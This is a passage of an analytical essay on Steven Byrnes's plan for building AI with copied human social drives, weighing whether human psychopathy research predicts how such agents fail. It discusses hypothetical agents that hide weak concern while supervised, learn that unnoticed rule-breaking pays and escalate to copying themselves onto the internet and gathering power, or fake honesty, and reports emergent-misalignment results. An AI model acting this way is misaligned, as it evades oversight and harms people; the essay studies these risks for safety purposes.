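A weak drive is the error that best fits Premise 3. It comes in degrees, and people seem to differ in the same way. *Social drives 1* describes some people as overwhelmed by the wish to end a friend's suffering and others as not much bothered by it. A callousness scale would measure this difference, since its questions cover this kind of indifference.

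Even here, the scale can be misleading. Sympathy makes Zoe's suffering unpleasant for Maria, who can get relief either by helping Zoe or by looking away. Byrnes thinks people often look away. An agent with too much sympathy might therefore learn to avoid noticing anyone in distress, and an observer could easily rate it as callous. Strengthening its sympathy would then make its behaviour worse.

The two drives can also weaken separately, although Byrnes attributes both to one circuit. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly when someone makes eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she grows up wanting admiration much more than other people's happiness. A small error in an agent's sensitivity could change the balance between its motives in the same way.

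A missing drive differs in kind from a weak one, but it is uncertain whether any human lacks a social drive entirely. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a post first published in 2022, Byrnes writes that the drive to feel liked seems to be essentially absent in some psychopaths. If so, these people must differ from the manipulators who seem especially keen on admiration, and they may be too rare for the taxometric studies to have detected. A callousness scale would give someone with no sympathy a very high score, but it might give the same score to someone with a little sympathy.

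Some researchers think an agent could acquire empathy without a special drive. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally from how brains learn what is rewarding, and that evolution did not have to add it for its social benefits. If a stranger's injury and the agent's own injury produce similar patterns, the bad feeling attached to one should spread to the other. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that have something in common, such as tofu and feta. On his view, an agent without the drive might flinch at a stranger's injury at first, but stop after learning that nothing bad happens to the agent itself.

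If Byrnes is right, a programmer could also accidentally remove sympathy while leaving all the code for it in place. In his account, the brain learns what its own pain looks like only while it is attending to its own body. If a programmer let that learning continue while the agent thought about other people, the agent would gradually learn that it feels no pain when Zoe does, and the reading in step 3 would fall toward zero. An agent that seemed sympathetic in early tests would then fail later ones.

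### Concern for the wrong beings

Byrnes calls the set of beings whose feelings trigger an agent's social drives its "moral circle". The circle can be too small, so that the agent cares no more about people than most people care about bacteria. It can also be too large, so that the agent looks after the welfare of teddy bears with resources it could have spent on people.

Throughout history, people have often cared about too few others. Most people who owned slaves were presumably not psychopaths, and many must have loved their families. *Social drives 1* describes how ordinary people shut others out by not thinking about them, by seeing them as objects, enemies or unimportant, or by persuading themselves that the sufferers are doing fine. Sympathy itself gives people a motive to shut others out, because each way of doing so makes others' suffering easier for them to bear.

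The circle of people someone cares about can grow or shrink by degrees, but a person just outside it may get no concern at all. A callousness scale would largely miss this, because a slave owner who was tender with his children and felt guilty about lying to his neighbours would get a low score. The DSM-5 specifier for limited prosocial emotions requires the features to appear across different relationships and settings, which would tend to exclude a child who is callous toward only one group.

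An artificial agent could also draw the boundary of whom it cares about where no human would. People's innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and Byrnes thinks they reliably lead people to care about family members. A detector that programmers trained on video might treat a film character as a person but fail to recognize a living woman who communicates only by text. Byrnes would also deliberately introduce some differences, such as tuning the detectors to people and not to animals, and relying on people's wishes to protect animals.

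The agent might also care about the right beings but misread their feelings. Suppose the concept that programmers label "happiness" actually tracks smiling. The agent would want people to smile, and the difference might not matter until it found a way to produce smiles without happiness. Byrnes describes a dilemma about whether to keep updating such labels. If programmers keep adding new examples, the agent will eventually encounter situations where the examples no longer reflect what the programmers meant. If they stop, the agent's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old labels mean something else. People misread one another too, but they don't depend on a programmer's labels to know what happiness is.

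### A reversed sign

With *F* at −1, the agent enjoys Zoe's pain. Byrnes thinks this reversal is a normal part of human psychology, but that people direct it at their enemies. A programmer who misplaced a minus sign could apply it to everyone. The reward would jump from −2 to +2 without the agent ever being indifferent.

The nearest human counterpart is the sadist, who enjoys other people's suffering even when he has no quarrel with them. Such people exist, but it is unclear whether any of them has the drive reversed toward everyone. A callousness scale would measure the error only up to a point, because it runs from concern to indifference and has little room for anything beyond. On the PCL-R item for lack of empathy, for example, a man who ignores a victim's pain and a man who enjoys it could both get the top score.

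This error also becomes more dangerous as the rest of the copy improves. An agent that reads feelings as well as a kind person does would know exactly what hurts, so it could torture people more effectively than one that reads feelings badly.

Leaving out the drives aimed at enemies should lower the risk, but Byrnes thinks an agent that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others. In his account, people read others' feelings using what they have learned from their own. He suggests that programmers might have to include spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training, unless they find another way to teach the agent about it. Any version that keeps some spite also has a negative setting that an error could make stronger or more common.

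### Sympathy without Approval Reward

An agent could have strong sympathy and still be ruthless. By itself, Sympathy Reward makes an agent want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, but it doesn't make the agent care whether they agreed to this. Byrnes imagines a superintelligent agent that straps everyone to tables and gives them heroin, or kills everyone and fills the universe with whatever material feels the most pleasure.

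Byrnes sees the same pull in ordinary people. In *Social drives 1*, he writes that sympathy gives people some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and that it helped motivate lobotomies. Most people don't act on such impulses. He credits this to Approval Reward, the desire to be thought well of, which leads people to take pride in being honest, following social norms and respecting others' wishes.

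This agent would be unsafe, though not callous in the usual sense. Other people's suffering would move it more than anything else, so it would do well on any question about whether it cares how people feel. It might do badly on questions about guilt, if guilt depends on Approval Reward. A total score would average the two results and place the agent near the middle of the callousness scale, even though no point on that scale describes a copy that has lost one of its two drives.

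Human variation shows little sign of this. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people have an especially weak drive to be admired but fairly typical compassion. They are not known for forcing pleasure on anyone. But they still have some of that drive, and other people can refuse their help, which might not be possible with a superintelligent agent.

The opposite error is an agent that wants approval but lacks sympathy. Its human counterpart, the charming manipulator, is more familiar. Byrnes thinks an agent could easily end up this way, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. The people whose approval it seeks will reward both if they can't tell the difference.

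### Sound drives in an unusual agent

An agent might have a perfect copy of both drives and still develop motives unlike a person's. In Byrnes's account, the brain uses its own bodily feelings to learn to read other people's feelings. An agent with no body would have no pain or warmth to learn from, so it would depend on programmers' labels.

Upbringing matters as well. Byrnes notes that an agent could learn sympathy from watching videos but could not acquire Approval Reward that way, because nobody on the screen is thinking about the agent. It would have to interact with live people who respond to what it does. A programmer who copied the circuit correctly but trained the agent only on video would therefore produce an agent with sympathy but no Approval Reward.

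The lack of equals is harder to fix. Byrnes presents this as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that people are honest partly because they can imagine someone catching them in a lie. A superintelligent agent could plan its lies so that getting caught was practically impossible. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist replies that people also behave well to live up to an ideal, and may care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble.

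Byrnes thinks some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if an agent acquires them in the right way. Dictators are the best human comparison, but a limited one. Lee Kuan Yew, for example, grew up without power, depended on other people throughout his life and could not rewrite anyone's brain.

Differences in body, upbringing and power all come in degrees, but an artificial agent could be far outside the human range on all three. A callousness scale would be least useful here, because it might accurately measure normal concern in an agent that was still weak and supervised, but give no information about how the agent would behave later.

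### How far human variation is a guide

The case for Premise 3 rests on the idea that people's social drives are the same machinery at different settings. Byrnes believes that personality differences come largely from differences in the strength of people's innate drives and reflexes. He compares genes to an agent's source code, with adjustable settings, and adult character to the trained agent. If he is right, engineers who copied the machinery faithfully but got some settings slightly wrong would produce an agent much like some possible person. The closer the copy, the better human variation would predict its faults. Byrnes similarly says that one advantage of following human templates is that designers can draw on human experience when imagining what might go wrong.

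The genetic evidence gives this idea some support, since many common variants each seem to have a tiny effect on psychopathic traits, as small changes to many settings would. But Byrnes acknowledges that nobody yet understands in detail how genetic settings produce adult motives. He hopes to work on this by comparing his theory with research on personality.

The case against the premise starts with the fact that human variation has already been filtered. Everyone alive has a genome that built a working brain, inherited from parents whose genomes did the same. Natural selection has long been removing versions of the social instincts that failed badly, and a normal childhood shapes those that remain. Psychologists measure only the variation that is left. No comparable process removes a programmer's errors before an agent is finished. A programmer can delete a line, reverse a sign or connect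 a reward to the wrong detector, and the program may run without reporting an error.

Engineers would test their agents and discard any that were openly cruel. These tests would remove the obvious errors, so a disproportionate share of the errors left in the agents that passed would be hidden. An agent that had learned to seem honest would be more likely to pass than an openly selfish one. Natural selection also lets some hidden faults through, but it had many generations to expose the rest.

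Byrnes's plan further weakens the premise that differences among people can predict how the agent would fail. He would omit spite and the desire for dominance, choose whose approval the agent seeks, and leave out love, play and loneliness because he sees no use for them in making an agent safe. These may all be good decisions, but each one makes the agent less like a human, and psychologists have never studied a person with that combination of instincts.

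Premise 3 is therefore reasonable for an otherwise close copy in which a drive is slightly too weak. But it supports the overall argument poorly, because the more serious errors either have no close human counterpart or have one that a callousness scale does not measure.

### Looking for signatures of psychopathy

If engineers can't count on errors being mild, they might try to detect them. One proposal, posted on an online AI safety forum, is to identify the computations that go wrong in psychopaths and keep those faults out of any advanced agent. Its author, a former student of the psychopathy researcher Arielle Baskin-Sommers, emphasises two experiments.

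In the first, from 2018, Drayton and colleagues tested 106 men in a high-security prison. Each man saw some dots and a figure who could see either all of them or only some. He then reported how many dots he could see or how many the figure could see. People are usually slower to report their own count when the figure sees a different number, which suggests that they take in the figure's view without trying to. This slowing was weaker in men with higher PCL-R scores. When these men had to report the figure's count, their own view distracted them as much as it did the other men.

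The second experiment, which Blair and colleagues published in 2004, tested learning from reward and punishment. Participants saw eight numbers, ten times each, and chose whether to press a key. Pressing it gained points for four of the numbers and lost points for the other four. Psychopaths learned to press for the winning numbers as well as other people did, but they pressed more often for the losing ones. Their errors did not decrease as the losses grew.

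The proposal concludes from these results that nobody should build an agent that doesn't automatically consider other minds or can't learn from punishment. An agent should have to predict how each action would affect others and take that prediction into account before acting.

The evidence doesn't support some of these claims about psychopathy. The proposal describes psychopaths as low in neuroticism, high in extraversion and extremely low in agreeableness, but in the studies that Lilienfeld and colleagues combined, total scores on Hare's checklists had almost no correlation with neuroticism or extraversion, and only a moderate one with low agreeableness. The proposal's author also conjectures that the weak response to what another person sees is the largest single ingredient of the cold, unemotional side of psychopathy. But the dot experiment measured what people notice about someone's line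 of sight, not whether they care about that person's feelings.

Byrnes raised another difficulty in reply to the proposal. Most people may get into the habit of considering other minds because they find it rewarding, and psychopaths may not develop the habit because they don't find it rewarding. Weak social drives would then explain the result of the dot experiment. Forcing an agent to model other minds would give it the habit but not the social drives that lead most people to develop it.

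An agent could also meet both conditions and be dangerous. An agent with a reversed sign would automatically consider other people's feelings because it would want them to suffer. And an agent that learned well from punishment might learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes warns that a ruthless agent with a strong aversion to getting caught would wait for a better plan. The proposal requires the agent to give weight to its effects on others, but Byrnes's reward function is meant to supply that part, and the two experiments don't show how to build it.

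One reader welcomed the proposal because a small error in copying the human brain could produce a psychopathic AI. That fear is reasonable if the copy loses its sympathy. But a small error could also produce an AI that cared about teddy bears instead of people, or wanted everyone on heroin, and a test for psychopathy might not detect it.

The same reader wanted tests that would work on both people and machines, but saw that they would be hard to design. Reaction times like those in the dot experiment probably mean little in a machine. A tester could instead put an agent in an elaborate simulated story and watch how it treats the characters, but this would tell us little unless the tester could check that the agent believed the story.

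## Whether weaker concern worsens conduct in proportion

Premise 4 is that weaker prosocial motives worsen conduct in proportion. If so, an artificial agent that cares 10% less about people than a typical person does should treat them about 10% worse. Two simple models show that whether this holds depends heavily on the agent's options. In both, *w* is the weight the agent gives to other people's interests, where *w* = 1 means counting them as much as its own and *w* = 0 means ignoring them.

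### Dividing a resource

Suppose an agent divides a supply of food with one other person and gives away a share *x*. The more food either of them has, the less an extra portion is worth. Economists often express this with a logarithm, which makes every doubling of a share equally valuable. The agent then chooses *x* to maximise:

ln(1 − *x*) + *w* ln(*x*)

At the best division, giving away a little more would cost the agent exactly as much as it values the other person's gain, so 1/(1 − *x*) = *w*/*x*. Solving for *x* gives:

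*x* = *w*/(1 + *w*)

An agent with *w* = 1 gives away half the food, and an agent with *w* = .5 gives away a third. Halving the agent's concern therefore reduces its gift by only a third. Even at *w* = .01, the other person gets about 1%.

The result changes if every portion is worth as much as the last. The agent then maximises (1 − *x*) + *wx*, so it keeps everything when *w* is below 1 and gives everything away when *w* is above 1. An agent with *w* = .99 gives the other person nothing, just as an agent with no concern would.

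The table also includes an intermediate case, where extra portions lose value only slightly (the value of each share is its size raised to the power 0.9).

| Weight on the other person (*w*) | Share given, logarithmic value | Share given, slightly diminishing value | Share given, constant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 72% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Any share |
| .9 | 47% | 26% | 0% |
| .8 | 44% | 10% | 0% |
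| .5 | 33% | 0.1% | 0% |

In the middle case, the gift shrinks smoothly as concern falls, but a 10% loss of concern nearly halves it and a 20% loss leaves the other person with a tenth of the food. So conduct can change by degrees and still get much worse after a small error.

Most people soon have enough food, so the logarithm describes fairly well how much they value more of it. It may not describe an artificial agent that wants computers or energy, because the millionth computer might be worth nearly as much to it as the first. The logarithm also makes it infinitely bad for the other person to have nothing, so any agent with a little concern leaves them something. An agent that merely added up benefits would not have this reason to leave anything.

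### Choosing whether to do harm

Many decisions, such as whether to tell a lie, don't allow a compromise. Suppose an agent repeatedly has the chance to do something that gains it *g* and does 1 unit of harm to someone else. It goes ahead whenever *g* is greater than *w*, the weight it gives to that harm. If the gains on offer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes a share 1 − *w* of these chances. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the share is 1 − *w*/10.

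| Weight on others (*w*) | Harmful acts taken, gains from 0 to 1 | Harmful acts taken, gains from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90% |
| .9 | 10% | 91% |
| .5 | 50% | 95% |
| .1 | 90% | 99% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

With small gains, Premise 4 holds exactly, since each loss of .1 in concern adds 10 percentage points of harmful acts. With large gains, concern hardly matters, and the agent with *w* = 1 does harm 90% of the time, as often as an agent with *w* = .1 does when the gains are small. The result depends only on the ratio of concern to the largest gain, so making the gains ten times as large has the same effect as removing nine tenths of the agent's concern. An engineer could copy human sympathy perfectly and still get much worse conduct by giving the agent more power than any person has.

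The agent with *w* = 1 is not callous, since it does harm only when it gains more than the victim loses. A strict utilitarian might approve. Most people would still object if someone stole their money on the grounds that he would enjoy it more, because they want others to respect their refusal as well as weigh their losses.

The even spread of gains is also a convenient assumption. If nine tenths of the opportunities offered a gain between .7 and .8, an agent with *w* = .85 would reject all of these, while an agent with *w* = .65 would accept them all. And percentages don't apply to a single irreversible act, such as seizing control of a country, which the agent either commits or doesn't.

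Instead of strengthening an agent's concern, engineers might try to reduce how much it values large gains. A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* recommends building agents that value a huge gain little more than a small one, an idea from a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an agent would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. In the model, this would move the agent from the right-hand column toward the middle one. Byrnes replied that the same preference could make the agent's advice useless. If people paid it for a plan to stop some other, dangerous AI, it might give them a plan they were sure to like rather than risk the payment on an honest plan they might reject.

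### Harm and psychopathy scores

Nobody can measure *w* directly in people, but researchers can check whether violence, reoffending and sexual coercion rise steadily with psychopathy scores or jump near the PCL-R cutoff of 30. *Violent recidivism in criminal psychopaths* (Serin, 1996), a Canadian study, followed 81 offenders for an average of 30 months and divided them into nonpsychopaths, a mixed group and psychopaths. The numbers of offenders below are calculated from the study's percentages.

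| Group | Offenders | Reoffended | Reoffended violently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonpsychopaths | 20 | 8 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| Mixed | 41 | 21 (51%) | 3 (7%) |
| Psychopaths | 20 | 17 (85%) | 5 (25%) |

Both kinds of reoffending rise more between the second and third groups than between the first and second, which could mean a jump at some score. But the figures for violent reoffending depend on only eight people, and chance could plausibly explain the difference between three in 41 and five in 20. With only three broad groups, we also can't distinguish a jump at one score from a curve that gets steeper.

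In a survey of 638 adults in British households, violent incidents rose exponentially with scores on the screening version of Hare's checklist, which runs from 0 to 24. People with 11 points or more made up 2.1% of the population but accounted for 18.7% of the incidents, nearly 11 times as many per person as everyone else. An exponential rise is smooth but not proportional. If each point raised violence by 20%, ten points would multiply it by about six. However, few people in a household survey have high scores, so the steep end of the curve is uncertain.

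Other results also count against a sharp divide at the cutoff. Across 11 studies of 2,412 offenders in German-speaking countries, the cutoffs for psychopathy identified only 27% of those who later reoffended violently, along with 12% of those who did not, so most violent reoffenders scored below the cutoffs. Gatner and Kropp (2022) found that higher PCL-R scores went with higher costs from later crimes among 188 Canadian federal prisoners. Guay and colleagues inferred "a gradual rather than a step function" for sexual coercion from similar results in criminals and non-criminals, but a trait could predict coercion equally well in both groups and still have an uneven effect within each.

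None of these studies compared people scoring just below 30 with people scoring just above it. Even if one had, the error of about 3 points in a single rating would make a sudden jump look gradual. The human evidence fits a gradual rise, perhaps one that gets steeper, but it can't rule out a fairly abrupt change.

A larger difficulty for Premise 4 is that callousness may explain little of the rise. *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on violence inside prisons and hospitals. In one meta-analysis, PCL-R scores correlated at .17 with physical violence, which corresponds to a gap of almost 3 points between violent and non-violent people. In another, institutional violence correlated at .22 with Factor 2 and .12 with Factor 1, which contains the callous traits. Factor 1 therefore accounts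 for only about 1% of the variation in violence. The paper defends the checklist against critics of its use in death-penalty cases, and Hare, a co-author, receives royalties from the checklist's sale, so Olver and colleagues had no reason to choose unflattering numbers.

Such comparisons favor Factor 2 because it partly measures past misconduct, which tends to predict future misconduct. Violence is also a poor test of concern, because a man with a bad temper may hit someone he cares about, and a callous man may see nothing to gain from hitting anyone. Studies of fraud or exploitation would better show how conduct changes as concern weakens.

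Psychopathic traits might also become dangerous only in combination. *Interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing* (Weiss, 2021) tested whether fearless dominance, or boldness, goes with aggression and other disruptive behaviour only in people who are also very impulsive. It found no significant interaction of this kind in a large correctional sample. This is mildly reassuring about hidden thresholds, but the study did not test the combination of boldness and a lack of concern for others.

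Circumstances can produce a lot of violence even where few people have high PCL-R scores. In the Mexican prison studied in *Predicting Institutional Violence*, the average score was only 14, and one of 114 prisoners scored above 30. Within three months, 24 of the 114 had been violent, though nobody was seriously injured. Crowding, threats and provocation can all increase what someone with ordinary concern for others gains from a violent act, or reduce what they lose by it. The human data also come from people with roughly human power, so they correspond to the column with small gains and are little evidence about the column with large ones.

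### Sympathy that is too weak or too strong

In people, more concern for others is usually an improvement, and only the high end of a callousness scale is bad. But Byrnes's Sympathy Reward can be too strong as well as too weak. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he varies its strength while keeping an agent's other motives the same. An extremely weak Sympathy Reward does nothing, while an extremely strong one overrides everything else, and the agent forces pleasure on people whether they want it or not. He argues that there should be a range in between where sympathy matters without overriding the agent's other motives.

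Byrnes presents this as a debate with himself, and his pessimistic side objects that the argument is "not airtight". The division problem shows why, because when every portion is worth as much as the last, the agent goes from giving nothing to giving everything at a single value of *w*, with no range in between. A workable range exists only if the agent's motives trade off gradually, and engineers would have to arrange or check that. They would also have to find the range, and he calls the right setting an open question.

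Power could narrow the range of safe values for *w*, the weight an agent gives to others' welfare, or remove it. Suppose the agent loses 2 units of reward whenever it overrides someone's refusal, which is roughly the role Byrnes gives to Approval Reward. If a harmful act does 1 unit of harm, the agent loses *w* + 2 by committing it. If the most it can gain from such an act is 3, it needs a *w* of at least 1 to resist every temptation. The agent might also force help on people who refuse it. If its help is worth at most 1 unit to the recipient, the agent values giving it at up to *w*, and will override a refusal to give that much help when *w* is above 2. Any value from 1 to 2 is therefore safe.

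If the agent's power doubles, its largest gain is 6 and its forced help is worth up to 2. It then needs a *w* of at least 4 to resist temptation but at most 1 to leave people alone, so no amount of sympathy is safe. Tripling its reluctance to override a refusal, from 2 units to 6, makes any *w* from 0 to 3 safe. In this example, the only remedy is stronger respect for people's wishes, because adjusting sympathy in either direction exchanges one kind of harm for another.

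Ordinary people feel sympathy but don't force their friends into a life of artificial bliss, which is some evidence that a workable range exists. Byrnes's pessimistic side doubts that this would last. An agent with both drives might slowly change social norms, without ever violating the norms of the day, until forced bliss became normal. His optimistic side replies that an agent that cared about norms would notice where the changes were leading and object. A human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single powerful agent could plan ahead. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable, and that avoiding it depends on getting the balance right.

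### Good conduct without a chance of being caught

The choice model so far leaves out punishment. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting caught and would lose 10 units if it were. The expected loss is 1 unit, so the agent does harm only when its gain is greater than *w* + 1. If gains range from 0 to 1, neither an agent with *w* = .9 nor one with *w* = .2 ever does harm, and an observer would see no difference between them. If there is no chance of getting caught, the first agent does harm 10% of the time and the second 80%.

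Tests under supervision would therefore not reveal weak concern, which can become obvious all at once when supervision fails. Byrnes's pessimistic side fears this in a superintelligent agent. He took the fear seriously partly because, when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed.

On reflection, he decided that his real motive was pride in being honest and correct, not fear of getting caught. He dislikes falling short of this even in private. He dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly worries about annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, he should feel the opposite.

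In the model, pride of this kind adds a penalty that doesn't depend on the chance of discovery. If the agent with *w* = .2 lost a further 1 unit of self-respect by being dishonest, it would stay honest with nobody watching, as long as it stood to gain no more than 1.2. But one unusually scrupulous person's introspection is weak evidence about people in general, and Byrnes himself says his experience may not be typical.

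Byrnes thinks such pride survives a great difference in power only if it develops in the right way. He gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might take up wine because people he admires love it, or because he loves the taste and comes to admire others who share his passion. Byrnes thinks an agent that took up honesty because of people it admired would tend to learn whatever won their approval, including flattery and lies. He prefers the second route, in which an agent that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in being truthful and clear with others.

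He is still unsure how this second route works in the brain, and when he is pessimistic he calls the plan "Rube Goldberg", meaning needlessly complicated. If he is right about the route, measuring the strength of two copies' concern would not show whether they would behave alike without supervision. Copies with equally strong drives could behave alike under supervision and very differently without it, because they had become honest for different reasons.

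### How small lapses could grow

Both models keep *w* fixed, but a learning agent's motives change with experience. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines an agent whose reward depends only on what its trainers can observe. The agent breaks a minor rule, nobody notices, and it gets a reward for the result. It learns that breaking rules unnoticed is worthwhile, so it tries something slightly worse. After many such steps, it might copy itself onto the internet and start gathering power. A very small initial weakness could lead to a very large failure without any sudden change in the agent's motives.

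Byrnes contrasts this with a scenario in which an all-powerful being, Omega, offers him a series of secret deals. On the first day, Omega will save 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes lets a speck of dust irritate the eye of a distant alien. He accepts. Each day's deal is worse than the last, and by the tenth day Omega offers Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea in return for destroying a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. Byrnes refuses, although nobody would ever know. He finds the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant in itself, so he doesn't learn that secret cruelty is rewarding.

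This story gives Premise 4 some support. If an agent's sympathy grew with the number of victims, even very weak sympathy would stop it from destroying a planet for a cup of tea. Weak concern would do the most damage in closer cases, where the agent had a lot to gain. But Byrnes's Sympathy Reward depends on how the agent feels when it thinks about the victims, and that feeling may be no stronger for a billion victims than for one.

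In 2025 Byrnes attributed part of this difference to pauses in learning. The human brain learns what another person is like when someone is physically present. He argued that it stops updating what it has learned when nobody is there, so people don't unlearn their compassion for those they can't see. He also linked such pauses to a lack of ruthlessness more generally.

By the time he wrote *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he had decided this association was a mistake. Pausing an agent's learning can preserve what it has already learned, but by itself it produces things like phobias and risk aversion, not kindness. He turns down Omega's worst deals because his reward function responds to the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy. An engineer therefore couldn't make a ruthless agent kind by freezing its motives early. If the agent's reward responded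 only to what its trainers could see, freezing would at best stop it from getting worse.

### Sudden and gradual changes in language models

Nobody has built an agent with a copy of human social instincts, so nobody can test directly how one would fail. Engineers have changed the character of large language models by training them further, but these models contain no copied Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that a language model produces text almost entirely because a person would write it in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AGI would produce it as part of a plan to get something it wants. Experiments on language models can therefore show how a trained system may change, but not how weak sympathy would affect an agent's conduct.

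In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect did not appear when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain it.

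A narrow fault in training caused a broad change in behaviour, which would be surprising if small errors always had small effects. But the model still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions, so it had not simply turned into a different type of agent.

Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect later that year by training smaller models on bad medical advice, among other things. In one version, training could change the model only by adding a single adjustable pattern to its internal activity. The pattern changed direction within a short stretch of training, and harmful answers increased sharply over the same stretch, most clearly when the researchers amplified the pattern. Both changes were sudden even though the training examples were equally bad throughout.

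Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers found more gradual changes when they studied *persona vectors*, which are patterns of internal activity that accompany traits such as malice and flattery. Adding more of a pattern strengthened the corresponding trait. When further training shifted a model along one of these patterns, the size of the shift predicted how strongly the model would later show the trait.

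The two findings are compatible, because a trait can vary by degrees and still change quickly as a model is trained. An engineer who found little change in an agent's callousness between two points in training could not safely assume that the next stretch of training would change it just as little.
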